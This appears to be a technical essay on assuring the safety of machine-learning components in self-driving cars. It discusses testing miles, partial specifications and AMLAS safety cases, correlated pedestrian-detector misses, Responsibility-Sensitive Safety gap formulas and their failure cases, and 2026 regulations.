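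Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to measure their rates of less severe crashes, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) reports rates well below those of human drivers. Testing can therefore show more than the fourth premise suggests, but only after deployment. The cars drove all 271 million miles without a human driver, so Waymo had to judge them fit to drive alone before it could collect any of this data. Newer fleets have driven far fewer miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Tesla's robotaxis had covered 10 million miles by December 2026, though it was unclear whether this included supervised driving.

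Waymo's total also combines miles from many software releases. The company explains that smaller groups of miles would give less certain results, and that researchers studying automatic emergency braking often pool several manufacturers' systems. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's average effect so far, but a poor way to judge a new release, so Waymo evaluates each release separately before it goes out. A release that stayed in service for one month would collect only about 17 million miles at the spring 2026 pace.

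To count miles driven by old software towards a new release, an assessor has to assume that the new software is no worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example in which version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that A is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than if the assessor ignored A's record. The last figure is so high because the method is deliberately pessimistic and assumes the worst case consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs.

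It seems hard to justify 99% confidence in a retrained network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that developers probably cannot use any data from earlier versions of a learned component, because nobody can explain the models well enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are stricter and would not count earlier data after a change to even one line of planning code.

### Bounding a component from outside

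A speed cap is the simplest example of an outside limit. A few lines of ordinary code sit between the model and the motor and pass on the lower of two numbers:

v = min(v_model, v_max)

Hand-written code caps the speed request sent to the motor at v_max, whatever speed the model outputs. Engineers can trace and verify this code with classical methods, and it works just as well after the model is retrained. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly wrote their driving limits to apply to any car, however its software works.

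Simple safety devices can also reduce the amount of road testing needed. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) considered an assessor who is 90% confident before any road test that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor is this confident because verified subsystems without machine learning back up the learned ones. To raise that confidence to 95%, the road test has to move the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1. Under the paper's pessimistic assumptions, n miles without a death multiply the odds by about e^(n × 1.08 × 10⁻⁸), so 69 million miles are enough. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

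The reduction depends entirely on that initial 90%, which a speed cap alone could hardly justify. Zhao and colleagues also point out that retraining changes which failures the safety subsystem has to deal with. For instance, if a new model tends to brake later than the old one, the emergency brake will have to handle harder cases even though its code hasn't changed.

A more basic difficulty is that such limits restrict harm without ensuring competence. A car that never leaves its parking space obeys the speed cap, never runs a red light and never follows another car too closely. An engineer could add a requirement that the car turn left within a reasonable time whenever the gap in traffic is safe, but would then have to define "reasonable" and "safe" for every junction, which is the kind of work that learning was supposed to replace. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, as when a car obeys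 the speed cap by standing still in a motorway lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require their limits to allow agile driving, since an overly defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

Many limits also rely on information that only a learned component can supply. The speed cap needs only a speed sensor, but a rule to stay 2 m away from pedestrians does not protect a pedestrian whom the detector misses. The National Academies recommend caution when the system's confidence is low. If the system cannot identify an object 100 m ahead, the car should slow down as it approaches, and it should leave a very large margin around an unfamiliar object that might move. These precautions do not help when the system makes a mistake with high confidence.

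The argument therefore supports setting limits by hand only where engineers can express a harm in quantities that the car measures reliably. Engineers still need other evidence that the car can drive. They also need evidence that the limits are right, since the five premises don't show that people will choose the right numbers.

### Reasons other than opacity

Even if networks became fully readable, engineers would keep many hand-set parameters, partly because of liability. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based their limits on the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. After a crash, a company can show a court what following distance it required and whether the car kept it, and the injured person's lawyer can argue that the distance was too short.

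Regulators also find numbers convenient. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left some parameter values open for discussion with regulators. When the Dutch authority approved cutting Tesla's speed margin from 50% to 10%, anyone could understand the change without knowing how the network works.

Engineers also set limits for comfort, which can conflict with safety. Passengers dislike hard braking, so engineers might cap deceleration at 3 metres per second squared in normal driving. If the same cap applied in an emergency, a car travelling at 50 km/h would need 32 m to stop, compared with 12 m at full braking. The specification therefore has to state which limits the car may break, and when.

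Finally, a limit is usually quicker to change than a model. Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis in spring 2026 because its software could let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company tightened its weather restrictions and sent the cars an interim update while it developed the full remedy. Tighter restrictions keep cars away from places where they might encounter deep water, but do not make them better at recognizing it. The restrictions presumably also rule out some trips that the cars could have made safely.

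## Writing requirements for a component that learns its task

Engineers usually turn to learning when nobody can write down the full rule for a task. A programmer could turn a complete specification straight into code, so having one would make the learning unnecessary. (ACAS Xu, whose networks only compressed a complete table, was an exception.)

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, say that before training a component, developers should check whether an ordinary program would do the job, and write the program if it would. The requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs learning, but radar or laser sensors and conventional signal processing can meet the requirement "detect all obstacles within 10 metres" because they can find solid objects without identifying them. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so the obstacle requirement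 is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things. A car that should allow for people changing direction suddenly still has to identify which obstacles are people.

For testing, the missing specification is a bigger problem than the opacity. The car safety standard ISO 26262 recommends many checking methods, and Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of these would remain usable, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones. About half of the testing methods remain usable for a readable component with no specification, compared with 97% for an unreadable component with a specification. For verification methods such as code inspection, the shares are 50% and 26%, respectively.

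### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki propose using a partial specification, a set of requirements that constrain a component without defining its whole task. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each valid input, while a partial one must allow at least one and may allow several. A partial specification still covers every input, which a training set cannot do. For example, the requirement "nothing over 8 feet tall is a pedestrian" applies to every possible image.

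For a detector F that answers yes or no to an image I, two useful forms are

sufficient condition: if I satisfies C₁, then F(I) = yes

necessary condition: if F(I) = yes, then I satisfies C₂

A sufficient condition might be that the image contains an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright. The height limit of 8 feet is a necessary condition. The specification allows either answer for an object that satisfies the height limit but not the description of the body. This covers many of the hard cases, such as a person in a wheelchair or someone half hidden by a van.

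To check the description of the body against a photograph, a program must find legs, arms and a head, which nobody can define in pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest using jointed body models that people can inspect, although such models also learn partly from examples. Height is easier to check because a car can measure it with other sensors.

### Requirements for a pedestrian detector

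The most familiar requirement is a performance threshold, such as "the detector shall find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m". Engineers need a second threshold for false alarms, since a detector that reported a pedestrian everywhere would never miss one. They also have to define a correct detection. A common rule compares the detector's box with the true box around the person, and requires their overlap to be at least half of the total area they cover. Under this rule, if a detector notices a distant child but draws too loose a box, the detection counts as a false alarm, even though braking would have been right.

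Thresholds also treat errors as equal when their consequences differ. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous than reading it as 70. Similarly, missing a person on the pavement is less serious than missing one in the car's path.

Robustness requirements say how the output should respond when the input changes. If g is a change that should make no difference, such as shifting the picture one pixel to the right or adding light snow, the requirement is

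F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

Engineers can use such a rule to create new test images from old ones. They still need correct labels, because a detector that is consistently wrong also satisfies the rule. They also have to decide how much snow counts as light, because enough snow will hide a person.

Other requirements limit the outputs themselves. A detected pedestrian should be under 8 feet tall and should not appear to move at 80 km/h. A simple program can check these limits while the car is driving, without knowing the right answer. But the checks only catch false alarms, so a detector that never reports a pedestrian would pass all of them.

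Data requirements apply to the images used for training and testing. They might call for pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 m, seen from all sides, with some partly hidden. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) sets requirements of this kind for British roads and checks a public data set, JAAD, against them. The check found gaps that an overall accuracy score on JAAD would not have shown. The recordings came from North America and Eastern Europe and did not include pelican crossings, a British type with traffic lights. They also had no fog, running pedestrians, people with umbrellas or people with disabilities. In most images, the pedestrians were much closer than the 50 m at which the car had to make its decision.

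Finally, engineers can use human perception as the standard. A requirement might read: "if at least 95 of 100 people shown an image for half a second report a pedestrian, the detector shall report one too." This avoids having to define a pedestrian, because people recognise pedestrians reliably without being able to say how. Engineers can also set a limit for snow by adding more until people start to fail, and require the detector to work up to that point. Hawkins and colleagues give a medical example, in which the acceptable error rates for cancer screening take account of what human experts achieve. But people also miss pedestrians, especially at night, and a car with radar should be able to do better. Human judgments also depend on how they are collected. In one study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model that read eye scans made 30% fewer errors after researchers replaced a majority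 vote of three specialists with labels the same specialists had agreed on.

### From a hazard to a number

A team at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for deriving such requirements and collecting evidence that a component meets them. The result is a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting.

The process starts with the classical hazard analysis and requirements for the whole vehicle. Safety engineers assign part of the job to the learned component, and can assign it less if a conventional sensor or a human driver provides a backup. Engineers and machine learning developers then translate that part into performance and robustness requirements, and derive data requirements from those. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. After training, the developers test the model on data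 that had no influence on it, install it in the vehicle's software and test the combination. If any stage fails, they may have to return to an earlier one.

Gauerhof and colleagues show how this works at a pedestrian crossing. Their vehicle requirement is that the car "shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing". From 50 m away, the detector must therefore identify anyone on the crossing or within a metre of it. It must miss a person in no more than one frame out of five, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. It must also place each person within 50 cm of their true position. To support this position requirement, every labelled box in the training data must contain the whole pedestrian, since a box that cut off an arm could make a position error look smaller than it was.

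A written chain like this lets other people check the reasoning. For instance, the 50 m is supposed to be the distance in which a car stops comfortably from 60 km/h if it loses 20 km/h each second. At that rate, braking takes three seconds and only 25 m. Either the figure includes another 1.5 seconds of travel that the paper does not mention, or it is too large.

The method does not supply the numbers. Hawkins and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as an input from regulators or experts. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system. They took their figure of 93% from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked in simulation that it was adequate.

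SMIRK, Borg and colleagues' emergency braking system, runs only in a simulator. The simulated setting is a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, yet the safety case still needed 34 kinds of document. The team considered two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. A driver can brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but cannot counteract unnecessary emergency braking. So the team allowed the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, but to raise a false alarm in no more than 0.1% of images.

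In internal tests, the detector found 99.9% of pedestrians. It found only 78% of those who were entering or leaving the camera's view and so touched the edge of the picture. These images made up 0.6% of the test set and accounted for 169 of the 191 misses.

### Missing the same person ten times

Suppose a requirement allows a detector to miss a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and the car records ten frames as it approaches someone. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing that person in every frame is

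0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³

This would be good enough for any safety standard. But suppose the detector always recognises 95% of pedestrians and never recognises the other 5%, whose appearance is unusual. It still misses 5% of frames, and the chance that it misses a randomly chosen pedestrian all ten times is now 5%.

Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Let q be the share of pedestrians whom the detector always misses, and e the rate at which it misses everyone else, independently in each frame. Then

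share of frames missed = q + (1 − q)·e

chance of missing all ten = q + (1 − q)·e¹⁰

The requirement limits only the first quantity, while the second depends almost entirely on q. For example, one pedestrian in 1,000 might hold an umbrella low enough to hide their head and shoulders. If the detector always misses these people and misses everyone else in 4.9% of frames, the total miss rate is 5%, which the requirement allows. The chance of ten misses is then 0.1%, ten billion times what it would be if misses were independent. Retraining that cuts the rate for everyone else to 1% lowers the total to 1.1% but leaves the chance of ten misses at 0.1%.

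Extra frames of the same people do not help to measure q. To be 95% confident that q is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 randomly chosen pedestrians, and the detector must detect each of them in at least one frame. Borg and colleagues ran their final check on 208,884 images, but these showed only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

The detector's misses were also far from independent. Without its add-on for rejecting unfamiliar images, it missed 210 of about 152,000 pedestrian images within 80 m. If those misses had been independent, about three of the five-frame sequences in the test would have contained two or more of them, but the team counted 201.

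The add-on is an anomaly detector, meant to stop the car from braking for cones and other objects unlike the training images. It cut false alarms within 80 m from 0.21% of images to 0.015%. It also raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 m from 0.18% to 3.2%, which was below the 7% limit, so the system passed. But more than 90% of the additional misses were of the construction worker, and all of the training figures had worn casual or business clothes. Since the construction worker appeared in about a third of the images, the system must have missed that figure in roughly 9% of frames within 50 m, which is over the limit.

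In SMIRK, once the anomaly detector rejects an object, that object stays rejected, whatever later frames contain. Wrongly rejecting a person once at 40 m can therefore mean the car never brakes for them, and the average miss rate per frame is a very poor guide to how often this would happen.

Requirements can limit repeated misses directly. The limit of one missed frame in five at the crossing is meant to do this, but Gauerhof and colleagues had no way to test it. Borg and colleagues adopted a weaker version that required 99% of five-frame sequences to comply. When they reported results, they allowed 3% of sequences to fail instead of 1%. The complete system failed in 2.3%, so it met the 3% limit but not the 99% requirement. Even if a system met the 99% requirement, all of its failures could involve the same kind of person.

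It is better to set a separate threshold for each group and condition, although this protects only the groups that someone has thought to list. Borg and colleagues reported results separately for men, women, children, runners and people at the edge of the picture, and the problem with the construction worker is visible only because they did.

### Tracing a threshold back to failures per hour

The AMLAS guidance gives little detail on how to get from an acceptable risk to a figure for a particular model. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, also at York, work through the example of a lane-keeping system on a US highway, which uses a camera and a network that finds the lane markings.

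One derivation starts from a requirement that the probability of the car leaving its safe area be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Perception is allowed 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour of this, which limits the probability that the car's estimated position in the lane is wrong by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row, or about 1.4 seconds. Two requirements that a developer can test follow from this limit. The network must find more than 91% of lane markings, and more than 99.5% of the markings it reports must be real.

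The paper adds a fixed format for requirements. Each requirement specifies the operating conditions, what to measure, the limit, the number of frames it applies to, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence required. "The detector shall be 95% accurate" would be incomplete because it leaves out the number of frames and the conditions. Engineers write requirements for one narrow set of conditions, such as sunny weather, and then add others, such as rain, until they cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). Because each set of conditions has its own requirements, a good average in sunshine cannot make up for poor results in rain.

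Shahbeigi and colleagues also require developers to remove any fault that makes the system fail every time on a particular input, such as a pedestrian it always misses. Developers may not assign the fault a small probability instead. If validation finds a repeatable failure, the earlier assumptions are invalid and the team has to go through the safety process again. This is the right rule, though it can only apply to failures that testing uncovers.

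The arithmetic is less convincing. To allow for errors that come in runs, the paper assumes that errors become 5% more likely with each frame. It requires the chance of 143 errors in a row to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and concludes that the initial error rate p must be below 2.7%. Multiplying the terms

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p

does produce that limit. But if p is 2.7%, the terms exceed 1 after about 75 frames, and a probability cannot be greater than 1. The requirement that the paper finally adopts is an accuracy of at least 88.9%, which permits an error rate of 11.1%, four times the calculated limit. Shahbeigi and colleagues justify this by pointing to other safeguards and test results, and leave the full derivation to later work. The example shows what a complete chain of reasoning would look like, but nobody should copy its numbers.

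### What standards and regulators require in 2026

The main standards for cars mostly tell developers to justify their own requirements. Under ISO 21448, the 2022 standard for hazards that occur without a malfunction, developers test known dangerous situations, search for unknown ones, and estimate how likely the remaining unknown ones are. If the remaining risk is too high, they have to change the system. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including safety requirements and data. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full ISO standard. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around a safety case and sets no pass mark for performance. None of these documents gives the right figure for a threshold, so a company that chose 93% would have to defend its choice.

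The UN moved in the same direction on 24 June 2026, when its forum for vehicle regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum adopted two parallel texts, a UN Regulation (number 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) and a Global Technical Regulation. Manufacturers must use a safety case and a company-wide safety management system to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The technical regulation also calls for simulated, track and road tests, followed by monitoring once the vehicles are in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Monitoring matters for rare kinds of pedestrian because a large fleet will meet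 many more of them than any test programme. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* it called them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

Aviation is moving more slowly. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has published guidance for machine learning that assists or cooperates with people. It has also put out for consultation a proposed new version that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and a third level of AI. Neither document is binding. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the comments in September 2026, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Requirements for particular areas of aviation are to follow.

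The industry's own standard, ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, is also unfinished. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on the seventh draft, gave a target publication date of June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft in late October, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

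The 2025 draft takes what its committee calls a performance-based approach, on the grounds that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". After the example of the ten frames, this claim is hard to accept unless the thresholds cover repeated errors and rare groups as well as averages. But the draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the two most critical of aviation's assurance levels, A and B, so developers could not use it for a component whose failure might cause a crash.

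## Numeric limits and the guarantees they give

Engineers can only test whether a car meets a requirement such as "miss no more than 7% of pedestrians". Limits on how the car moves can give stronger guarantees, because distances and speeds obey simple physics. For example, a mathematician can prove that a large enough gap to the car in front prevents a rear-end crash.

The best-known set of such limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a driving model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed at Mobileye. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. A car should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where the view is limited, and it should avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

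RSS offers a conditional guarantee, which is a proof that no harm of a given kind occurs as long as stated assumptions hold. Here the harm is a crash that the car itself causes, and many of the assumptions concern what other drivers will do. RSS does not guarantee that the car will never crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars beside it from steering into it.

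### The safe following distance

Suppose a car travelling at speed v_r follows another travelling at v_f in a single lane, and the front car brakes hard. RSS calculates the gap the rear car needs in the worst case its assumptions allow. In that case, the rear car accelerates at a_accel for a response time ρ before it starts braking. It then brakes at b_min, the weakest braking the proof allows for, while the front car brakes at b_max, the strongest.

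During the response time, the rear car covers v_r ρ at its original speed, plus a_accel ρ²/2 because it is accelerating. By the end of that time, its speed is v_r + ρ a_accel. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so its braking distance is v²/(2b). The rear car's braking distance is therefore (v_r + ρ a_accel)²/(2 b_min).

The front car also keeps moving while it brakes, for v_f²/(2 b_max), and the rear car can use that distance too. The safe gap is therefore

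d_min = v_r ρ + a_accel ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ a_accel)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative.

The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions, and a crash could in principle happen earlier. The proof rules this out by assuming that b_min is smaller than b_max, so the front car loses speed faster than the rear car. Once the front car is the slower of the two, it stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula covers both. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, works through the possible cases and shows that the argument depends on b_min being smaller than b_max.

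Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction to extend the guarantee from a single emergency to a whole journey. The car sets off only when the gap is safe. If the gap later becomes unsafe, the car may accelerate at no more than a_accel during its response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula guarantees that the car hits nothing in front while it does this. If the car has stopped, it may not move off until the gap is safe, and the same argument then applies again.

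Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the result with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof. They also proved that the distance is minimal, meaning that with any smaller gap the worst case ends in a collision. Their model of the car's motion leaves out tyre friction, which would have made the proof much harder.

### Why the proof can ignore the software

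This reasoning does not depend on how the car decides what to do. During the response time, the software may choose any acceleration up to a_accel, for any reason. After that, the proof relies only on the car braking. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) describes RSS as treating each vehicle as a black box and imposing a contract on it. Retraining the network therefore does not affect the proof, just as it does not affect a speed cap.

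Hasuo considers it hard to prove that a car's complex learned controller always keeps the contract, and recommends wrapping the controller in a simpler guard that takes over the braking when the gap is about to become unsafe.

The guard also needs accurate measurements. If the front car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and can brake at 9.8 m/s², overestimating its speed by 1 m/s makes the calculated gap about 2.5 m too short.

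When several cars are nearby, the software can calculate a limit for each one separately and obey the strictest. This works because RSS makes only the rear car responsible for the gap. If the front car also had to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind, it could have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

Each type of situation needs its own formula and proof. For example, when two cars approach each other on a narrow road, both have to stop, so the safe gap is the sum of their stopping distances. Hasuo points out that the number of situations is huge, though each rule has to be proved only once. If a car's rules are incomplete, it has guarantees only for the situations those rules cover.

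### What the parameters assume

The formula has four hand-set parameters: ρ, a_accel, b_min and b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that these control a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. For example, b_max is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. If it is very large, the assumption is almost never wrong, but the rear car keeps so much distance that it obstructs traffic. If b_max were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. With a small b_max the rear car can drive normally, but if the front car brakes harder than assumed, the proof no longer applies and the cars may crash.

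Physics does not determine the parameter values, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them. They accept that the values may differ between robotic cars and human drivers, and may change on wet or icy roads. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as a culturally sensitive balance that developers can tune to what each society expects. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies a software library for RSS, calls its values "only suggestions and open for discussion".

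One way to choose the values is to match a rule drivers already learn. German drivers are taught to leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 50 m at 100 km/h. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) sets b_min so that RSS roughly agrees with this rule. It uses 0.6 seconds for ρ, 5 m/s² for a_accel, 6 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max, which gives a gap of 48 m at 100 km/h.

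The result assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s². If the front car braked at 9.8 m/s², its stopping distance would be about 9 m shorter, and in the formula's worst case the rear car would hit it at about 37 km/h.

### When the brakes are worse than assumed

In a review of RSS that Intel supported, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated how much the safe gap depends on the road and the brakes. In their example, both cars travel at 25 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds and the rear car may accelerate at 0.3 g until it brakes. (1 g is 9.81 m/s², about the hardest braking that most cars are designed for.) If the front car can brake at up to 1 g, the terms of the formula are as follows:

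| | Rear car brakes at 0.6 g | Rear car brakes at 0.3 g |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during response time | 12.9 m | 12.9 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 59.5 m | 119.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance (subtracted) | 31.9 m | 31.9 m |
| Safe gap | 40.5 m | 100.1 m |

Now suppose that the car expects at least 0.6 g from its brakes and keeps a gap of 40.5 m, but the road is slippery and it gets only 0.3 g. The front car makes an emergency stop and comes to rest after 31.9 m, so the rear car has 72.4 m before it reaches the front car's bumper. It uses up 12.9 m before it starts to brake, by which time its speed has risen to 26.5 m/s. This leaves 59.5 m for braking, and its speed at the end of that distance is

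√(26.47² − 2 × 2.943 × 59.5) ≈ 18.7 m/s

The rear car therefore hits the stationary front car at about 67 km/h. This idealised calculation assumes steady braking on a flat, straight road and a rear car that does the worst thing the rule permits until it brakes. But it shows how abruptly the guarantee ends. The cars do not touch if the rear car brakes at 0.6 g, but at 0.3 g it still has half of its kinetic energy when it hits.

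An error about the front car can be just as serious. Koopman and colleagues imagine the front car hitting a boulder that falls onto the road and stopping almost instantly. A rear car with good brakes and a gap of 40.5 m would then crash at about 19.4 m/s (70 km/h).

They list several other ways the assumptions can fail. The front car might slide backwards down an icy hill, or swerve to reveal a much slower vehicle just ahead. A third car might cut in too close. The road could freeze suddenly, or a lorry could spill its load on it. The rear car's brakes might overheat, get wet in a puddle or fail altogether. Even on the same stretch of road, the front car's tyres may be on a cleared track while the rear car's are on ice.

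Downhill slopes and bends also reduce braking. On a 6% downhill slope, gravity reduces each car's deceleration by about 0.06 g, which raises the safe gap in the example from 40.5 m to 45 m. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for braking.

How much these failures matter depends partly on what b_min means, and descriptions of RSS differ on this. Koopman and colleagues define it as the least braking the car is capable of. Hasuo defines it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, and cites an example value of 4 m/s². A car that can brake at 8 m/s² but calculates its gap from 4 m/s² has a large reserve if the road turns out to be slippery, whereas a car that uses its full capability in the calculation has none.

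Eberhart and colleagues offer a way to keep part of a guarantee when an assumption fails. In their example, a car must pull over and stop at a chosen place. One rule guarantees that it gets there without a crash if the surrounding cars keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the car falls back on the basic RSS rule. It may then miss the stopping place, but it still avoids a collision. Eberhart and colleagues proved the combined system's guarantees for both cases. The fallback also has assumptions, including the limit on how hard the front car brakes.

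### A collision missing from the formula

Koopman and colleagues also found crashes that the original formula does not detect. Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 25 m/s. The rear one can brake at 1 g, but the front one, perhaps a lorry with poor brakes, can brake at only 0.3 g. The other values are as before. The front vehicle needs 106 m to stop and the rear one less than 49 m, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero.

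A zero gap is unsafe because the front car starts to slow down while the rear car is still speeding up. The gap shrinks by 0.7 m before the rear car brakes, and by another 0.6 m before its stronger brakes bring the two speeds level. A rear car that starts less than 1.4 m behind hits the front car during this time, even though its calculated stopping point is far behind the front car's. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases, which gives the gap when the two speeds are equal.

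The original proof assumed that the front car can brake harder than the rear car, and it is valid under that assumption. The assumption nearly always holds with cautious parameter values. It fails when engineers use more precise values to shorten the gap, for instance when the vehicle ahead is a lorry with weak brakes. Anyone who refines the parameters therefore has to check that the proof still covers the new values.

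### Dividing the conditions into small regions

Permissiveness is how freely a system can act without breaking its safety limits. A car that keeps 727 m behind every other car is safe from rear-end crashes but hardly anyone would want to use it. Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe gap at 25 m/s for many combinations of braking, and these are some of their results:

| Front car's strongest braking | Rear car brakes at 1 g or more | At least 0.6 g | At least 0.3 g | At least 0.05 g |
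|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 1.4 m | 2.2 m | 25.7 m | 621 m |
| 1 g | 16.7 m | 40.5 m | 100.1 m | 695 m |
| Over 1 g | 48.6 m | 72.4 m | 131.9 m | 727 m |

The bottom row has no upper limit on the front car's braking, and its figures match those for a front car that stops instantly. The right-hand column gives figures for a rear car on ice.

If the ODD includes icy roads and the car uses one gap for all conditions, it has to keep about 700 m even on a dry summer day. With cars 5 m long travelling at 25 m/s, a lane can carry about 2,000 cars an hour with gaps of 40.5 m, 860 with 100 m and 120 with 727 m. In practice, other drivers would move into such a long gap well before the car could establish it.

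Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small regions, which they call micro-ODDs. One region might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a steep road with patches of ice. Engineers prove a safe gap for the worst case within each region. While driving, the car estimates which region it is in and uses that region's gap. It can also switch regions in advance, for example by slowing down before a bridge in near-freezing weather because bridges freeze before other roads. Developers could start with a few regions in which the car drives very cautiously, and add less restrictive ones as they validate them.

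The proof then holds within each region, and the uncertainty moves to the choice of region. For a crash of the type that the proof rules out,

P(crash) ≤ P(an assumption is false)

so the proof is worth only as much as the car's judgment of the conditions. Suppose that the front car makes an emergency stop once in 1,000 hours of driving, and that once in 10,000 such stops the car wrongly believes that the road is dry. If the two are independent and every such mistake causes a crash, there is one crash in 10 million hours. Mobileye's target is one death in a billion hours. Few of these crashes might be fatal, but the two events are not independent either, since ice makes it more likely that the front car gets into trouble.

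Koopman and colleagues argue that their proposal puts uncertainty into a form that engineers can work with, though they acknowledge that it might look like "just shuffling uncertainty around". A car can combine weather reports, maps and messages from other vehicles to judge how likely ice is, without fully trusting any one of them. This seems right, but they left the mathematics for combining this evidence to later work. The car also needs a way to measure grip, and they suggest that it could try its brakes occasionally.

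Choosing the right region a moment too late can also cause a crash. A car 40.5 m behind another is too close if its tyres turn out to allow only 0.3 g of braking, because it then needs a gap of 100 m. If the front car continues at 25 m/s, the rear car has to brake as hard as it can for about two seconds before the gap is safe for its new, lower speed, and the proof does not guarantee that it can avoid a crash during that time.

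### The fixed driver in UN Regulation 157

Some regulators have set fixed values. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 automated lane keeping on motorways, took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) describes the amendment that raised the top speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes. Britain still approves these systems under the regulation, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

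A copy of the regulation on Lexploria, a legal research site, contains a table of minimum following distances for speeds up to 60 km/h. Each distance is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap, which rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, giving 26.7 m at the higher speed. At 60 km/h, RSS with the values in Koopman's example gives 22.5 m if the car can brake at 0.6 g and 50.4 m if it can brake at only 0.3 g. The table therefore requires slightly more distance than RSS on a good road and much less on a slippery one. Compliance with the table is much easier to check, because an inspector needs only the speed and the distance.

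The regulation also requires the system to avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated skilled and attentive driver would have avoided it. Which collisions count as preventable therefore depends on the numbers in the driver model, as de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) found when they compared four models in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*.

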